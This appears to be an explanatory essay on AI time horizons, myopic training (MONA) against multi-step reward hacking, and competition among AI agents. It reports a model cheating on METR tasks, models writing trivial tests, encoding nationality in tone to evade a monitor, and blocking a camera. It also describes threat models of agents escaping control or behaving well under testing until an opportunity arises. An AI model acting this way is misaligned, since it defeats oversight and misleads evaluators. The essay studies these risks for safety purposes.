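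The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon can also require different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

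Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

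One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can check a week's worth of coding within minutes, but it may take decades to find out whether a pension fund invested well. A long time horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI would manage a pension fund well.

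The evidence that developers compete on task length is mostly indirect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows rivalry over the pace of AI research, but not over METR's measure of task length. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that developers focus disproportionately on coding, which would raise their scores on METR's mostly software-based tasks whether or not that was their aim.

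A high score can also come from cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

### The case for keeping AI myopic

Some researchers want to limit how far ahead a capable AI plans. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for this and defines *long-term planning agents* as systems that prefer whichever plan best serves a goal over a long period. If people can withhold such a system's reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to take that power away from them.

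Suppose an agent loses 5 units of reward now if it escapes human control, but gains 0.1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.9 in total, so the agent is better off not escaping. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 9.9, so it is better off escaping. A short horizon helps in this example because the immediate loss is large. If the loss were only 0.5, the agent with γ = 0.9 would try to escape too.

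Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing can show a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent to be safe. The test is dangerous if the agent can escape, and if it can't, it may recognise the test and behave well until it has a better opportunity. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents, and that regulators track the resources needed to build them.

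A ban would also rule out uses in which foresight is valuable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method meant to keep some of that foresight.

### How MONA works

MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action makes a later one score well.

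For instance, the pension AI might write the fund's risk limits in March and choose investments in June, when a program scores them against those limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, part of the credit for a good score in June goes back to the decision in March. The AI can therefore learn to write limits that any investment would satisfy.

Ordinary training chooses each action to maximise the discounted sum of current and later rewards. MONA instead chooses the action at step i to maximise only

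rᵢ + aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward for that step and aᵢ is a supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The supervisor makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In March, the AI gets a score for how sensible its risk limits look, and nothing that happens in June changes that score.

Training an AI on a supervisor's immediate approval of each action means using a discount factor of γ = 0, but the AI needn't behave short-sightedly. If the supervisor approves of planting trees, the AI learns to plant them, even though its training doesn't reward it for the timber they will yield. It can therefore carry out a long plan one approved step at a time without being trained to pursue the plan's eventual results.

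Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look good to the supervisor.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. Both methods used the same rewards, and only the optimisation horizon differed.

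In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, which a trivial program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs. Both models tried writing same-answer tests during training, but MONA gave the test-writing step no credit when the program then passed them easily.

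In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the English applicant. The monitor rarely detected this. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the MONA model's performance stayed the same, while the ordinarily trained model's fell sharply.

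The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned one point, and the game ended when the camera detected a box in the hole. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Fully myopic agents pushed one box in, as intended. Adding noise to the approval signal, to imitate a supervisor with poor foresight, made the myopic agent less reliable. But even with a lot of noise, at least one longer horizon gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

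In another version of the loan experiment, the supervisor made its estimate by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The hidden signals reappeared because the copy also responded to them. MONA's protection depends on the supervisor judging a plan by whether it looks good, not by how it turns out.

These results show that the mechanism works in environments designed to encourage multi-step hacks. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and there were no rivals.

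### What a short horizon costs

Under myopic training, preventing slow harms can depend on the supervisor's judgement. If neither the rules nor the supervisor's estimate accounts for the loss of the forest, a MONA agent has no reason to spare it. The supervisor may also be short-sighted. Trustees who have to beat other funds this year could approve of felling, and the AI would then learn to favour short-term gains as they do. Competition could therefore shorten the AI's effective horizon through its supervisor, although this is an inference that Farquhar and colleagues did not test.

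Myopic agents may also lose to far-sighted ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled expert observers and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move, because a human supervisor wouldn't have approved of it in advance. They say a MONA agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one "almost by definition".

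When the measured reward is misleading, MONA reduces performance less than the scores suggest. In the coding task, the MONA agent scored lower but wrote better programs. Customers who can see only the score would still choose the other agent, so a developer that is alone in adopting MONA could lose business even if its AI is better. The ban proposed by Cohen and colleagues would avoid this problem by applying to every developer, if regulators could enforce it across borders.

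Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable AI, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They don't recommend it for current systems because, as they wrote in 2025, developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. METR did detect cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cheating still prevented METR from measuring the model, which suggests that hacking already interferes with evaluation.

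A myopically trained agent may not stay myopic. MONA removes the incentive to hack over several steps, but a model may have learned long-term aims elsewhere, such as from the character its developer tried to give it. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo's 2020 objection that a model could learn to optimise over longer periods internally, whatever the training objective. Further training could also bring the incentive back. If a pension company took a MONA model and trained it in the ordinary way on yearly returns, the model would again have an incentive to write loose risk limits in March. The experiments trained each agent by only one of the two methods, so they don't show how quickly the model's behaviour would change.

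Designers can compromise between MONA and ordinary training by optimising over the next M steps and using approval for everything beyond. This gives the agent more foresight of its own than MONA does, but also more room for hacks. Designers also have to decide what counts as a step. A step that covers a whole year's investments could contain an entire hack, while one that covers a single trade might leave the supervisor with thousands of judgements.

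### Which way competition pushes

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection because AI systems differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He expects companies under pressure from rivals to hand over more decisions to AI with less oversight. He also expects the AIs that spread most to be selfish, gaining influence at people's expense and deceiving them when that helps.

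This argument leaves open how patient the AIs will be. An AI could spread because it gets quick results or because it slowly accumulates resources. By the Price equation, patience becomes more common only if patient AIs leave more copies than impatient ones. If companies replace their AIs every few months based on recent scores, selection will probably favour quick results. If AIs can hold money or influence for decades, Hanson's and Christiano's arguments for patience become more relevant.

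*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. It warns that competition may favour agents with undesirable dispositions, which could involve either short or long planning horizons. For example, an agent might grab a shared resource before others can, or wait years to eliminate a competitor. In simulated markets, changing a single rival led one agent to invest more in the future and another to invest less.

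In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute Hendrycks's conclusion. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, because people with foresight choose which AIs to keep and can choose docile and obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. They agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous.

The comparison with domestication is strongest for traits that people can see. A breeder finds out within a year or two whether a dog is gentle, but trustees can't wait until 2070 to learn whether an AI cared about pensioners. They have to judge by signs such as the state of the forest, and an AI competing for the contract may learn to produce them. Human selection could therefore favour real concern for the future, a convincing imitation of it, or neither, depending on how well the trustees can check.

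### Protecting the fund without protecting the AI

An AI with a long-term plan needs enough time for the plan to work. Suppose a plan costs the pension fund £10 million now and pays £30 million in ten years. The AI's score again counts only what the fund earns while the AI holds the contract. If the trustees review the AI every year, with a 12% chance of replacing it each time, it has a 32% chance of surviving the nine reviews before the payment. The payment is then worth an average of £9.5 million to the AI, which is less than the plan costs, so the AI rejects the plan. With a single review in year five and the same 12% chance of replacement, the payment is worth £26.4 million and the AI accepts the plan.

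But reviewing managers less often also protects bad ones, and the danger is greater with AI. An agent that nobody can replace for five years has some of the freedom from human control that Cohen and colleagues want to prevent.

The trustees can avoid this by protecting the money and the plan instead of the AI. They could commit £10 million to the project for ten years, keep the right to replace the AI on any day, and require each successor to continue the project unless the trustees cancel it. For this to work, the AI's score must not depend on whether it is still in place in year ten. MONA meets this requirement because it would reward the AI now for a plan that the trustees judge to be good, whichever AI later collects the £30 million. Farquhar and colleagues don't propose this combination, which is an inference from MONA's design.

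Binding mandates can protect the forest. If every AI competing for the contract must limit felling to what grows back, none can win by clearing it. The rule removes the reward for haste, much as batch auctions remove the reward for being slightly faster, and it works even if the AIs don't care about the future. But it covers only the harms it names. A fund that adopts such a rule alone may also still report lower returns than funds that don't.

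Late evaluation is harder to combine with MONA. Rewarding the AI for the fund's value in ten years would encourage patience, but also any hidden trick that raised that value on paper. The loan experiment suggests that this danger returns even when the outcomes come from a fixed copy of the model. Trustees could still use late results to check their own estimates, without training the AI on them. But if they adjusted their approval to match those results too closely, some of the incentive to hack would come back.

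A better forecaster may help the trustees approve plans they can't assess themselves. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on how a plan will turn out. But they warn that traders might spot a hidden trick and bet that it will succeed. The trustees would then see a high forecast and reward the trick without knowing it was there.

Researchers have tested some of these protections separately. Agents seem to have taken better care of future rewards when they could guard territory in Perolat and colleagues' orchard experiment, and when clients had longer memories in Chiu and colleagues' job market experiment. But neither experiment pitted an AI with long-term aims against rivals with shorter horizons.
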